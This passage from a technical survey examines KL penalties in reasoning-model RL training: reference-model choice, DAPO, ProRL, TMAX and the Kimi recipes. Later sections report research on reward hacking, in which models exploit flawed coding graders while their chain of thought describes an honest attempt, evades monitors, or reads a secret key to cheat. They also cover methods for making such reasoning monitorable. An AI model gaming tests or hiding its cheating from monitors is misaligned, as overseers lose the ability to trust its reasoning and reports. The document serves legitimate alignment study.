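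An instruction-tuned reference is closer to what a reader would want, because its training examples are mostly explanations addressed to a user, in one language and in full sentences. But it may never have written thousands of tokens of trial and error. Where the reference would normally state its conclusion, the penalty discourages the policy from writing "wait, check the sign", even though that step is useful and readable. A strong penalty could therefore keep the reasoning tidy by keeping it short.

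Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the reference model should be trained on text similar to the task's. They used captioned pictures, and a language model trained on captions preserved the English better (25.1 BLEU) than one trained on Wikipedia articles (21.6). Training on both gave 23.6, so the larger corpus didn't make up for the poorer match. For their style tasks, which involved continuing passages from books, Ziegler and colleagues likewise fine-tuned GPT-2 on books before using it as the reference.

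For reasoning, the equivalent reference model is one that has already learned to write long chains of thought by imitation. A KL penalty toward it would not penalise backtracking much. The reference model could be trained on examples selected for clarity, but the penalty would also favour any bad habits in those examples.

### RL's Razor

The second premise depends on how far training without a penalty moves a model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied this as a question about forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings of each method and tested the resulting models on unrelated skills. Both methods improved performance on the new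 task, but GRPO left the old skills nearly unchanged while supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened them.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In a three-layer network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even and was then tested on pictures of clothes, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96, a figure Lambert also quotes). The reverse divergence, which KL penalties normally target, did almost as well at 0.93, and measures of how much the network's weights had changed reached at most 0.58. For the language models, the forward divergence had an R² of 0.71.

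To find out why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, the researchers varied whether the model learned from its own samples and whether it also learned from wrong answers. Only learning from its own samples reduced forgetting. A model trained this way can only reinforce what it already sometimes writes, so it tends to find a solution near its starting point.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a right-or-wrong reward without a penalty converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy can represent any distribution, a KL penalty would also select this policy as β approaches zero, so the earlier example would end with about 1 garbled response in 500 either way.

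These results support anchoring because they show that distance from the starting model matters. Sullivan and Koller suggest treating language drift as a kind of forgetting, in which a model loses the habit of writing like a person. If forgetting grows with KL divergence, limiting the divergence should preserve that habit. But the link is indirect, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested old skills on other tasks, and a model could keep all of those skills while its mathematical reasoning became unreadable.

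The same results also weaken the case, because the reinforcement learning runs stayed close to the starting model without a penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty by training Llama and Qwen models with its coefficient, β, set to 0.05 and to zero. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both settings, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. They too attribute the limited forgetting to training on the model's own samples.

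Sullivan and Koller reconcile this with their own findings by separating familiar tasks from new ones. When a model can already solve a problem some of the time, training makes those solutions more common and barely changes the model's language. When it has to find something new, the nearest solution may be far from its current behavior. If they are right, a penalty is least necessary on familiar tasks and most likely to interfere with learning on the tasks where it might protect readability. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their pattern holds for frontier models.

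### Recipes that kept the penalty

Several developers, including NVIDIA with ProRL, have kept a KL penalty while training on checkable answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL resets its reference model because divergence from a fixed reference accumulates until it dominates the objective and learning stalls.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's method of prolonged training with resets. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned long reasoning by imitation. They trained it on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.0001. Other developers had dropped the penalty because, they argued, a model naturally diverges from its starting point as it learns long reasoning. The NVIDIA team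 thought this applied mainly to pretrained models, and that a penalty still helped a model that could already write coherent chains of thought.

Their main reasons were stability and exploration. Without countermeasures, the policy's output became too uniform early in training, leaving GRPO with little variety to learn from. A small KL penalty and DAPO's looser clipping each slowed this, and the team used both. They also wanted to avoid overfitting to flaws in the reward. They mention readability only in passing, saying that the combination of penalty and clipping helps maintain "coherent, high-quality generations", and they tested accuracy and variety but not legibility.

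The resets also limit how well this method can keep reasoning readable. NVIDIA reset the reference model when scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes after the divergence had jumped. A penalty meant to preserve readable language should resist such a jump, but a reset removes the penalty for it. In the third of eight runs, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, even though the penalty was on. NVIDIA fixed this by deducting reward from responses that didn't end properly.

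Other recipes keep the penalty for similar reasons. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without a penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) keeps the penalty to preserve the model's "general language abilities". This reason is closer to a linguistic one, but it concerns capability and doesn't necessarily extend to the clarity of the reasoning.

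*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large production model trained with GRPO and a corrected version of the k3 estimator. Because a slightly older policy generates the responses, DeepSeek multiplies each token's k3 value by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older one's. This makes both the estimate and its gradient unbiased at each token. DeepSeek says the correction helps training converge stably. Plain k3 can produce a very large gradient when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the reference model gives a token 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.0001, the multiplier on that sample's gradient is −4,999. With the correction it is −8.5, as long as the current and older policies give the token the same probability.

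The correction also changes the opposite case, which matters more for readability. For the earlier strange token, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, it raises the multiplier from 1.00 to 8.5, the same as for k1 in the reward. DeepSeek's fix for instability therefore also removes the cap that made k3 weak against garbled text, although DeepSeek doesn't mention this benefit.

The size of the benefit depends on β, the strength of the penalty, which DeepSeek varies by domain. The company found that a weak penalty, or none at all, could improve performance in mathematics. The penalty is therefore likely to be weakest in a domain where models write some of their longest outcome-trained reasoning.

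DeepSeek uses other methods to keep the language consistent. On reasoning and agent tasks, the reward includes a term for language consistency. DeepSeek also generates training responses with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, and applies the same exclusions when it updates the policy. A strange token with a probability of 0.0001 will then rarely appear in a training response, so it has little chance of earning reward and becoming more common. DeepSeek reports that this combination, which doesn't need a reference model, preserves language consistency during training.

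## The case for dropping the penalty

DeepSeek's finding that mathematics can go better with a weak penalty, or none, matches what other developers had already decided. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, removed the penalty from GRPO altogether. They give their reasons in one short paragraph, and a point about rewards in the next paragraph strengthens the case. Put together, the reasoning is:

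1. A KL penalty keeps a model near its starting behaviour, which suits a chatbot that only needs aligning with human preferences.
2. A model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting behaviour.
3. A policy can exploit the flaws of a learned reward model, but a rule that checks the final answer leaves little to exploit.
4. Training on checked answers therefore doesn't need the penalty.

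Yu and colleagues use the third point only to explain their choice of reward. Lambert uses it to argue that the KL penalty matters less with checkable rewards, because they are much less prone to over-optimisation.

None of the premises in the argument for dropping the penalty concerns readability. Checking answers with a rule removes the need to protect a reward model, but it doesn't keep the text coherent, which was Ziegler and colleagues' other reason for the penalty.

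The second premise is also too weak to justify dropping the penalty. If a model drifts far during training, that could equally be a reason to restrict the drift. The argument works only if a model has to drift far to reason well, so that the penalty gets in the way.

In theory, a small penalty need not interfere much with learning. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always solves it, using the reference model's correct responses in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats for the whole response. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.007. The average reward rises by almost 2 under DAPO's scoring, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned long reasoning at this β, though its training regularly reset the reference model.

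A real network may take a less direct route. If it adopts a writing style that adds 0.1 nats per token, a 10,000-token response ends up 1,000 nats from the reference model. A penalty summed over the tokens is then 1, half the difference between a right and a wrong answer. ProRL introduced resets because accumulated divergence stalled learning, which suggests that something like this happens.

The third premise holds better for some tasks than for others. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems to have integer answers, which a program can compare easily. One problem asks for the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the rewritten version asks for k + m + n, where the original answer has the form k − m√n. The paper gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6, which makes the new answer 19. The correct original answer is 11 − 6√2, which also gives 19, so the checker would accept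 either. A policy can hardly exploit such coincidences on purpose, so the premise looks sound for competition mathematics.

Checks on computer work are easier to pass without doing the task. For *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 tasks for agents that work in a terminal, then had a language model audit them. The audit flagged 76% for tests too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the task, and another 11% for leaking the answer.

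### What the DAPO experiment tested

Yu and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 competition problems, sampling 16 responses to each. They tested it on AIME 2024 and averaged the results over 32 runs. They started with plain GRPO and added their changes one at a time.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
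| + a looser upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + averaging the loss over all tokens | 42% |
| + skipping questions with all right or all wrong responses | 50% |

The final score beat the 47% of a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point, with half as many training steps.

The five changes account for the whole 20-point gain, and removing the KL penalty isn't one of them. The paper doesn't give a β for the plain GRPO run, so it's unclear whether that run had a penalty. The experiment shows that a model can reach 50% without a reference model, but not what the same recipe would have scored with one, so the improvement from 30% to 50% is not evidence against the penalty.

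The paper offers some support for the second premise. Early in training the model almost never checked its earlier steps, but later it would interrupt itself to rethink a piece of geometry. It did so in ordinary English, so in that example at least, its reasoning stayed readable even though its behaviour had changed.

### Gibberish in long responses

Yu and colleagues observed that excessively long responses often contained "gibberish and repetitive words", and they argued that the way GRPO averages its loss failed to discourage this.

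GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then averages over responses, so every response counts equally. If a correct response has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one degenerates into gibberish and runs to 16,000, each token in the wrong response gets one sixteenth of the weight of a token in the correct one, and the gibberish is barely discouraged. DAPO averages over all 17,000 tokens, so each token has the same weight. The change added only one point of accuracy, but Yu and colleagues found that training became more stable and response length grew more healthily.

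This remedy works only when gibberish appears in responses with wrong answers. If the long response had reached the right answer, the new averaging would have reinforced its gibberish more strongly.

The length penalty discourages rambling more directly. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, the maximum length. A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. But the deduction depends only on length, so a response with 5,000 tokens of garbled reasoning incurs no deduction. Within the penalised range, a response gains 0.01 for every 41 tokens it saves. A policy can save tokens by reasoning more efficiently or by leaving out the small words that make a sentence easy to read.

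Yu and colleagues also monitored entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, and treated very high entropy as a sign of gibberish. This is a reasonable check for random text, but it would miss a model that had settled into a private shorthand, since its next token could be quite predictable. Their looser clipping limit was meant to help unlikely tokens become more common, but it also helps strange ones. With a limit of 28% per batch instead of 20%, the strange token in the earlier example could go from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.5 in 35 batches instead of 47.

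### Holding a model to its old mistakes

The claim that a KL penalty can hinder exploration has better experimental support. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied it with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They first taught the model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step in a fixed format. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for the right sum and 0 otherwise.

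The model's failures depended heavily on a few tokens, which Vassoyan and colleagues call "critical tokens". When it reached the extra digit, the model tended to continue as if the number were shorter. It never recovered from a mistake on a critical token, and the pretrained model was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. A standard KL penalty discourages the policy from departing from the reference model's behavior at the points where that behavior is wrong.

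Their solution was to multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight that reflects the reference model's certainty:

weight = ((H_max − H) / H_max)^a

Here H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities, H_max is the highest entropy possible, and a is an adjustable exponent. Suppose there are only two tokens and a is 1. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the weight is zero, so there is no penalty. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the weight is 0.53, and with 0.9999 and 0.0001 it is above 0.99.

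The model learned eight-digit addition much better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its starting value with the standard one. The weighted penalty kept its advantage across a wide range of exponents.

Despite their paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues argue for a more selective penalty. Their main comparison is between two penalties, rather than between a penalty and none, and the policy still incurs nearly the full penalty wherever the reference model is confident. They also acknowledge that their setup is restricted to one small model and one arithmetic task.

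A selective penalty might work rather well for keeping reasoning readable. The reference model is usually confident in the middle of a word or a stock phrase, so garbled text there would still be penalized heavily. Where an argument could go several ways, the policy would be freer to try an unusual step. The main weakness would be at the start of a sentence, where many words are plausible, so the penalty's weight is low and a switch into another language might incur little penalty. The addition experiment can't test any of this because the format of the working was fixed.

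### The cost of a second model

Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computing time, because the reference model no longer has to be stored or run on every response. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes. Training the policy commonly takes around 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The frozen copy therefore adds about an eighth to the memory needed. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a frozen copy of it at two bytes per parameter would take 5.6 terabytes.

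The effect on training time is smaller. The reference model needs no backward pass, the step that computes gradients, so running it adds roughly a third to the arithmetic of an update. But the update is only part of each training step, and when responses are long, much of the time goes to generating them. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses of up to 64,000 tokens. They cut the time per training step from 1,240 seconds to 601 by generating responses in four segments, so that finished ones didn't have to wait for the longest. Waiting for generation must therefore have taken about half of each original step.

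The savings are a good reason to drop the penalty if it has no useful effect, but a developer who looks only at accuracy may conclude too quickly that it has none.

### Who dropped it, and why

Three other recipes from 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and Magistral, also train without a KL penalty toward a reference model. The justification given for omitting the penalty varies among the recipes in the table below, from an argument to only a citation.

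| Recipe | Main use | Stated reason for dropping the penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Competition mathematics | Long reasoning diverges from the starting model anyway | Yu and colleagues |
| UloRL | Reasoning of up to 128,000 tokens | Follows DAPO | Du and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Coding and agent tasks | "to accelerate RL improvement" | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | General, coding and agent tasks | None given | Lambert |
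| TMAX | Terminal tasks | A small penalty lowered the reward | Ivison and colleagues |

In UloRL, Du and colleagues at Tencent followed DAPO in dropping the KL penalty, although two of DAPO's reasons for doing so were weaker in their setting. Their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already reason at length and scored 70.9% on AIME 2025, so training had to change it less than it would a pretrained model. They also used a language model instead of rules to check answers, because rules misjudged complicated ones. A policy might learn to fool such a judge, which was one of the original reasons for having a KL penalty. Training still worked, and accuracy rose to 85.1%.

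TMAX is the only recipe in the table whose developers report comparing runs with and without the penalty. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward. Ivison and colleagues report this in a single sentence without figures, so the size of either effect is unclear. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero and stabilised training in other ways, including sampling 32 responses per task. The resulting recipe raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks.

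Neither DAPO nor TMAX measures readability. Du and colleagues evaluate UloRL by its accuracy, entropy and speed, and the reason Lambert quotes for GLM-5 concerns only the speed of learning. The closest check was a small search for cheating, in which Ivison and colleagues read some of their trained model's chains of thought and found two clear cases. In one, the model had to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program. It wrote that its solution "cheats by accessing feal_key directly" and submitted it anyway. That reasoning was still readable after training without a reference penalty. But two examples are weak evidence about the rest, and the starting model had already been trained extensively in how to respond.

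### Does Kimi use a KL penalty?

Accounts of the Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seem to conflict. Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy at all. But in notes on the earlier K1.5, titled *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, Jiaqi (2025) derives the training objective from a "reference model". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also attributes to Kimi a loss that contains a log-ratio between two policies:

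loss = E[((1/η) × ln(π(y)/π_t(y)) − R(y) + b)²]

In this formula π_t is the policy at the start of the current round of training, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η controls how far the policy moves. The loss is zero when

π(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η(R(y) − b))

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, except that 1/η replaces β and the current policy replaces a fixed reference model. Jiaqi's notation likewise indexes the "reference model" by training round.

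The accounts are therefore compatible, because a term like this ties the policy to its own recent version, while Lambert's statement rules out a penalty toward a fixed earlier model. All three accounts are second-hand, and the two that contain the term don't establish that K3 still uses it. The difference between a recent and a fixed reference matters for readability because a term tied to a recent version limits how quickly the language can change, but its limit on how far the language can change weakens with every round. Replacing π_t after every round is equivalent to resetting the reference every round, so 100 rounds at 1/η = 0.1 allow as much movement from the original model as one phase with a KL penalty at β = 0.001.

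### From the reference model to the sampling policy

The mismatch that Lambert blames for failures in agent training comes from using one program to generate responses quickly and another to update the weights, as developers typically do. Because they round differently, the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. The generating program may also be using an older version of the policy, since agents often alternate between writing and using tools for more than 20 turns, and making every machine wait for the slowest agent would waste time. TMAX allows the generating program to lag by up to four steps.

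Training corrects for the mismatch with a ratio, which is a token's probability in the program that updates the model divided by its probability in the program that generates the text. For rare tokens, the ratio is very sensitive to small differences in probability. For example, 0.0001 and 0.00001 differ by less than 0.0001, but their ratio is 10. Ivison and colleagues saw instability grow after 10 turns and saw none in pilot runs with fewer than five.

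To limit the mismatch, TMAX uses DPPO, which ignores a token if its probability differs too much between the two programs, with a threshold of 0.1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that discards an entire response if the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies exceeds a limit at any position.

Like clipping, these methods barely constrain long-term drift. Suppose the original model gave a strange token a probability of 0.0001, the sampling policy gives it 0.49 and the current policy gives it 0.5. The current policy's log-ratio is 8.5 relative to the original model but only 0.02 relative to the sampling policy, which is too small to exceed any reasonable limit. DPPO is also looser than ordinary clipping for rare tokens. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.1 stays within its threshold, whereas a 20% clipping limit removes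 the incentive to go beyond 0.00012 in one batch.

A small KL divergence between the trained policy and the sampling policy doesn't guarantee good learning. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares several methods of training agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions. Every method ended with a divergence from the sampling policy between 0.0033 and 0.0038, but their rewards ranged from 0.275 to 0.337. The divergence would be just as small for an agent whose reasoning had become unreadable if the sampling policy had drifted with it.

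## The case that the penalty makes reasoning less truthful

Most developers who dropped the KL penalty did so for speed, stability or cost. A newer objection is that the penalty could make the chain of thought less faithful. Because the penalty also applies to the reasoning, it encourages the policy to reason in the reference model's usual words. If training changes what the model does, those words may no longer describe what it does, even though they would still be easy to read.

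Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed this by chance while reading training transcripts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) reports on two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the penalty. The model learned to cheat on coding tests at similar rates in both runs, but with the penalty, its reasoning much more often described an honest attempt before it cheated. The team published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, in June 2026.

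### Cheating on coding problems

The experiments used competitive programming problems, graded by a program that ran tests on the model's code. The team left three flaws in the grader that each let a submission pass without solving the problem. In the instructions, the team told the model about the flaws and asked it not to exploit them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The team kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so cheating was almost the only way to earn the 4 points.

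UK AISI trained the models with unmodified DAPO and with DAPO plus a reverse KL penalty (β = 0.02), keeping everything else the same. It then used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought matched the code that followed. Reasoning counted as unfaithful if it described an honest attempt but the code exploited the grader, or the reverse, which is a narrower test than faithfulness in general. A mismatch also doesn't show that the model secretly planned to cheat, since it may have tried to solve the problem and then fallen back on a memorised trick.

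Olmo-3-32B learned to cheat with and without the penalty. Its reasoning generally acknowledged the cheating without the penalty and was less faithful with it. This held in all three pairs of runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. In the single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it, so most of the unfaithfulness was there without the penalty. The team suspects that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had made honest-looking reasoning a strong habit. The post doesn't report checking the judge against human labels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

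### How the description disappears and the cheating stays

The team's preferred explanation is that the penalty suppresses the words that describe the exploit. Early in training, writing out a plan to cheat may help the model cheat, so the reward strengthens both the plan and the cheating. Once the model can produce the exploit without the plan, the plan no longer affects the reward, but the penalty still discourages writing it because the reference model rarely writes about cheating. The reasoning then moves back toward the reference model's usual text, which is an earnest attempt at the problem.

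Suppose the reference model describes the exploit in 1 response out of 10,000, and then uses it 90% of the time. In all other responses it describes an honest attempt, but uses the exploit anyway 1 time in 1,000. Compare a policy that always describes the exploit and uses it with one that always describes an honest attempt and uses it. If both otherwise keep the reference model's wording, their KL divergences in nats are:

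| Policy | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the exploit, then uses it | 9.21 | 0.11 | 9.32 |
| Describes an honest attempt, then uses the exploit | 0.00 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Both policies pass the tests every time. At β = 0.02, a penalty summed over the response is 0.19 for the open policy and 0.14 for the other. The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the 4 points for passing, but it is the only difference between their rewards. If the exploit failed without a written plan, the 4 points would easily outweigh the penalty, and training would preserve the plan.

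The formula for the optimal policy implies the same conclusion, since it keeps equally rewarded responses in the reference model's proportions, here about 11 mismatched responses for every open one. This property holds back truthful descriptions that the reference model would rarely write, just as it holds back garbled reasoning.

The same formula would favour open reasoning by 9 to 1 if the reference model used the exploit after an honest attempt only once in 100,000 responses. But that calculation assumes the penalty is in the reward. UK AISI put it in the loss, so reasoning that describes the exploit gets no credit for making the exploit less surprising in the code. The penalty on the reasoning tokens is 9.21 for text that describes the exploit and zero for honest-looking text, so it should push toward the honest-looking text at either exploit rate.

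The formula can't explain why removing the penalty helped Olmo, since it predicts the same proportions for any β above zero. The order in which the model learns could explain it. At the start of the example, responses that describe the exploit earn the points 90% of the time and other responses almost never do, so training makes the description much more common. Without a penalty, little makes the description rare again once the exploit has become a habit. The team hasn't shown that its runs followed this order, and suggests that developers look for it in their own training records.

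Some of the team's measurements fit the suppression account. Divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where an added reward had made the reasoning faithful. This is weaker support than it looks, because honest-looking reasoning resembles the reference model's text almost by definition. The team also considered whether the model had memorised three exploits that worked on every problem. Memorisation may well be part of the explanation, but the Olmo runs without a penalty had the same three exploits and mostly stayed faithful.

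The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss. UK AISI cites Vassoyan and colleagues for the claim that even a 1% share can constrain exploration, but that work used one small model on addition problems. The example gives a better reason why a small penalty could matter. Once the reward stops depending on the words, it no longer counteracts the penalty's effect on them.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

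The team interprets its results with a framework from Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), set out in *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*. The framework splits the reward in two:

R = R_out + R_cot

R_out depends on the prompt and output, and R_cot depends on the prompt and chain of thought. The two conflict if text that scores well on R_cot can't describe the reasoning needed to score well on R_out. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training on both when they conflict makes the chain of thought obscure or unfaithful.

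Rewards are aligned if the text that scores well on R_cot also describes how the model gets a high R_out. A reward for admitting to an exploit would be aligned. Rewards are orthogonal if R_cot doesn't depend on whether the text gives that description. The point a model gets for using the right markers is orthogonal, since the model can put any reasoning between them.

The coding experiments had no explicit reward for the content of the reasoning, but UK AISI argues that the KL penalty supplied an implicit one, because it acts like a small positive or negative reward on each reasoning token. The penalty most favors what the reference model would normally write, which is an honest attempt at the task, while the output that scores best on the tests exploits the grader. Reasoning that reads as an honest attempt can't also describe the exploit, so the team classes the penalty as in conflict with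 the reward for passing the tests.

That classification depends on the task. If the model could solve the problems honestly, the reference model's usual reasoning might describe the solution quite well, and the conflict would mostly disappear. The conflict also matters less when a model has to plan in writing to cheat. In that case, the team expects the reward for cheating to outweigh the penalty and keep the plan in the text.

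### Unfaithful reasoning without a penalty

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a similar pattern with no KL term in the training objective. They trained three models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from NVIDIA, on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only responses that exceeded it earned reward. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, but their reasoning was still mostly about how to stay within it.

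Across the three tasks, the trained models violated the instructions in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which contained no evidence of a violation for the monitor to detect.

The word-limit task also shows that unfaithful reasoning can affect behaviour. When Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' reasoning to the original, untrained models, those models exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer, but didn't mention exceeding the limit. A monitor therefore had to infer from the reasoning that the answer would be too long.

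Simple decisions may need even less written reasoning. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model learned through reinforcement learning to approve or reject loans based on attributes such as nationality or gender, but its reasoning rarely mentioned them.

Whether a model admits to cheating in its reasoning seems to depend a good deal on the starting model. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable graders. Both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, but the researchers never saw Kimi do so. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will admit to cheating. The penalty may remove admissions from a model that would otherwise make them, as with Olmo,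 but have little to remove from a model like Kimi.

### Penalising only the output, or rewarding faithfulness

If the KL penalty on reasoning tokens makes reasoning less truthful, one remedy is to apply the penalty only to the final code. When UK AISI tried this, unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half.

The example suggests that penalizing only the output should have worked better. Under that scheme, the penalty is 0.11 nats when the reasoning describes the exploit before using it, and 6.91 when it describes an honest attempt. But with the penalty in the loss, that difference doesn't reach the reasoning tokens, which could explain why the remedy was weak. It doesn't explain why about half the reasoning was still unfaithful when Olmo's was mostly faithful with no penalty. One possibility is that, because the same network writes the reasoning and the code, an update that pulls the code toward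 the reference model can also change the reasoning. The team has no full explanation, but the result suggests that direct suppression of the reasoning tokens is only part of the effect.

Penalizing unfaithful reasoning directly worked better. The team kept the KL penalty on all tokens and deducted 0.5 points whenever the judge found that the reasoning didn't match the code. The model still cheated, but nearly all its reasoning became faithful and described the cheating. The deduction is about ten times the 0.05 gap in the example, so it could plausibly outweigh the KL penalty while leaving a strong incentive to cheat for the 4 points. The same judge determined the deduction and measured the improvement, so a policy could learn to write what satisfies that judge. The team also says it doesn't know whether such training would have side effects.

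Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid using a judge. They reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. For each question the software samples several responses, then compares how probable an output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is on average across all the sampled chains of thought:

reward = (1/output length) × ln(probability after its own reasoning / average probability)

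Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.5 after the chain of thought that produced it and 0.1 after another chain. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. If the output were equally likely after either chain, the reward would be zero.

A policy could earn this reward by using some harmless phrase as a private signal that always precedes an exploit. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the policy for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. They use a chi-squared divergence, which is related to KL but grows faster when the policy makes a rare output common, and apply it only to output tokens. The reasoning can change freely, but a phrase that used to lead to honest code should still lead to it. This is a good argument for the output-only design, but it depends on rewarding the reasoning separately, which UK AISI's output-only run did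 not do.

They tested the method on a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming problems while hiding it from a monitor:

| Model | Cheated | Solved the problem | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward plus output penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

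The output penalty led to fewer false alarms and more correct solutions, but the monitor caught less of the cheating. One likely reason is that the reference model, which was the policy at the start of the new training, already paired innocent reasoning with bad code. In another experiment, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% with the output penalty and to zero without it. An output-only penalty preserves whatever connection between words and actions the reference model has, including a dishonest one.

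Yan and Hewitt instead had a language model infer from training records what the reward really favoured, then trained the policy to mention this in its reasoning. The share of violations that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The monitor also began to flag some correctly trained models, especially on a task where they judged other models' answers.

### Does open cheating make a model worse?

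In the coding experiments, models that had cheated with faithful reasoning behaved badly on unrelated tests about three times as often as models that had cheated with unfaithful reasoning. In these tests, UK AISI checked, among other things, whether the models would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Both the model trained without a penalty and the one trained with the penalty and the faithfulness deduction showed the higher rate, so it was associated with faithful reasoning rather than with the absence of a penalty.

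The team suggests that a model which repeatedly writes out its intention to cheat may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply than one that cheats by reflex, which may only memorise a trick. If so, a KL penalty would make cheating harder to detect but also less likely to spread to other behaviour.

Other results make this trade-off doubtful. In March, Golechha and colleagues reported nearly equal misalignment scores for the smaller Olmo model without a penalty (4.0%) and with β at 0.02 (4.3%). They also warned that unfaithful reasoning may make misalignment harder to detect, because the model doesn't discuss its goals openly. Part of the threefold difference could therefore come from tests missing misalignment when the reasoning is unfaithful. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct beyond cheating in either of their models, although GPT-OSS had cheated openly throughout training. Open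 cheating therefore doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour, at least on tasks with a large variety of exploits.

### Could this happen in commercial training?

The coding experiments made unfaithful cheating unusually easy. The prompt described the exploits, the same three worked on every problem, and honest work almost never earned a reward. A commercial developer's tasks would normally reward honest solutions more and have fewer exploits that work everywhere. However, the team chose these three exploits because Anthropic researchers had earlier found them in the company's real training tasks.

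The effect also requires a model that can cheat without writing out a plan. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several sets of tasks with known flaws, and found that they could almost always come up with an exploit without any written reasoning, though they don't usually do this unprompted. The written plan should be harder to drop for exploits that take many steps to work out.

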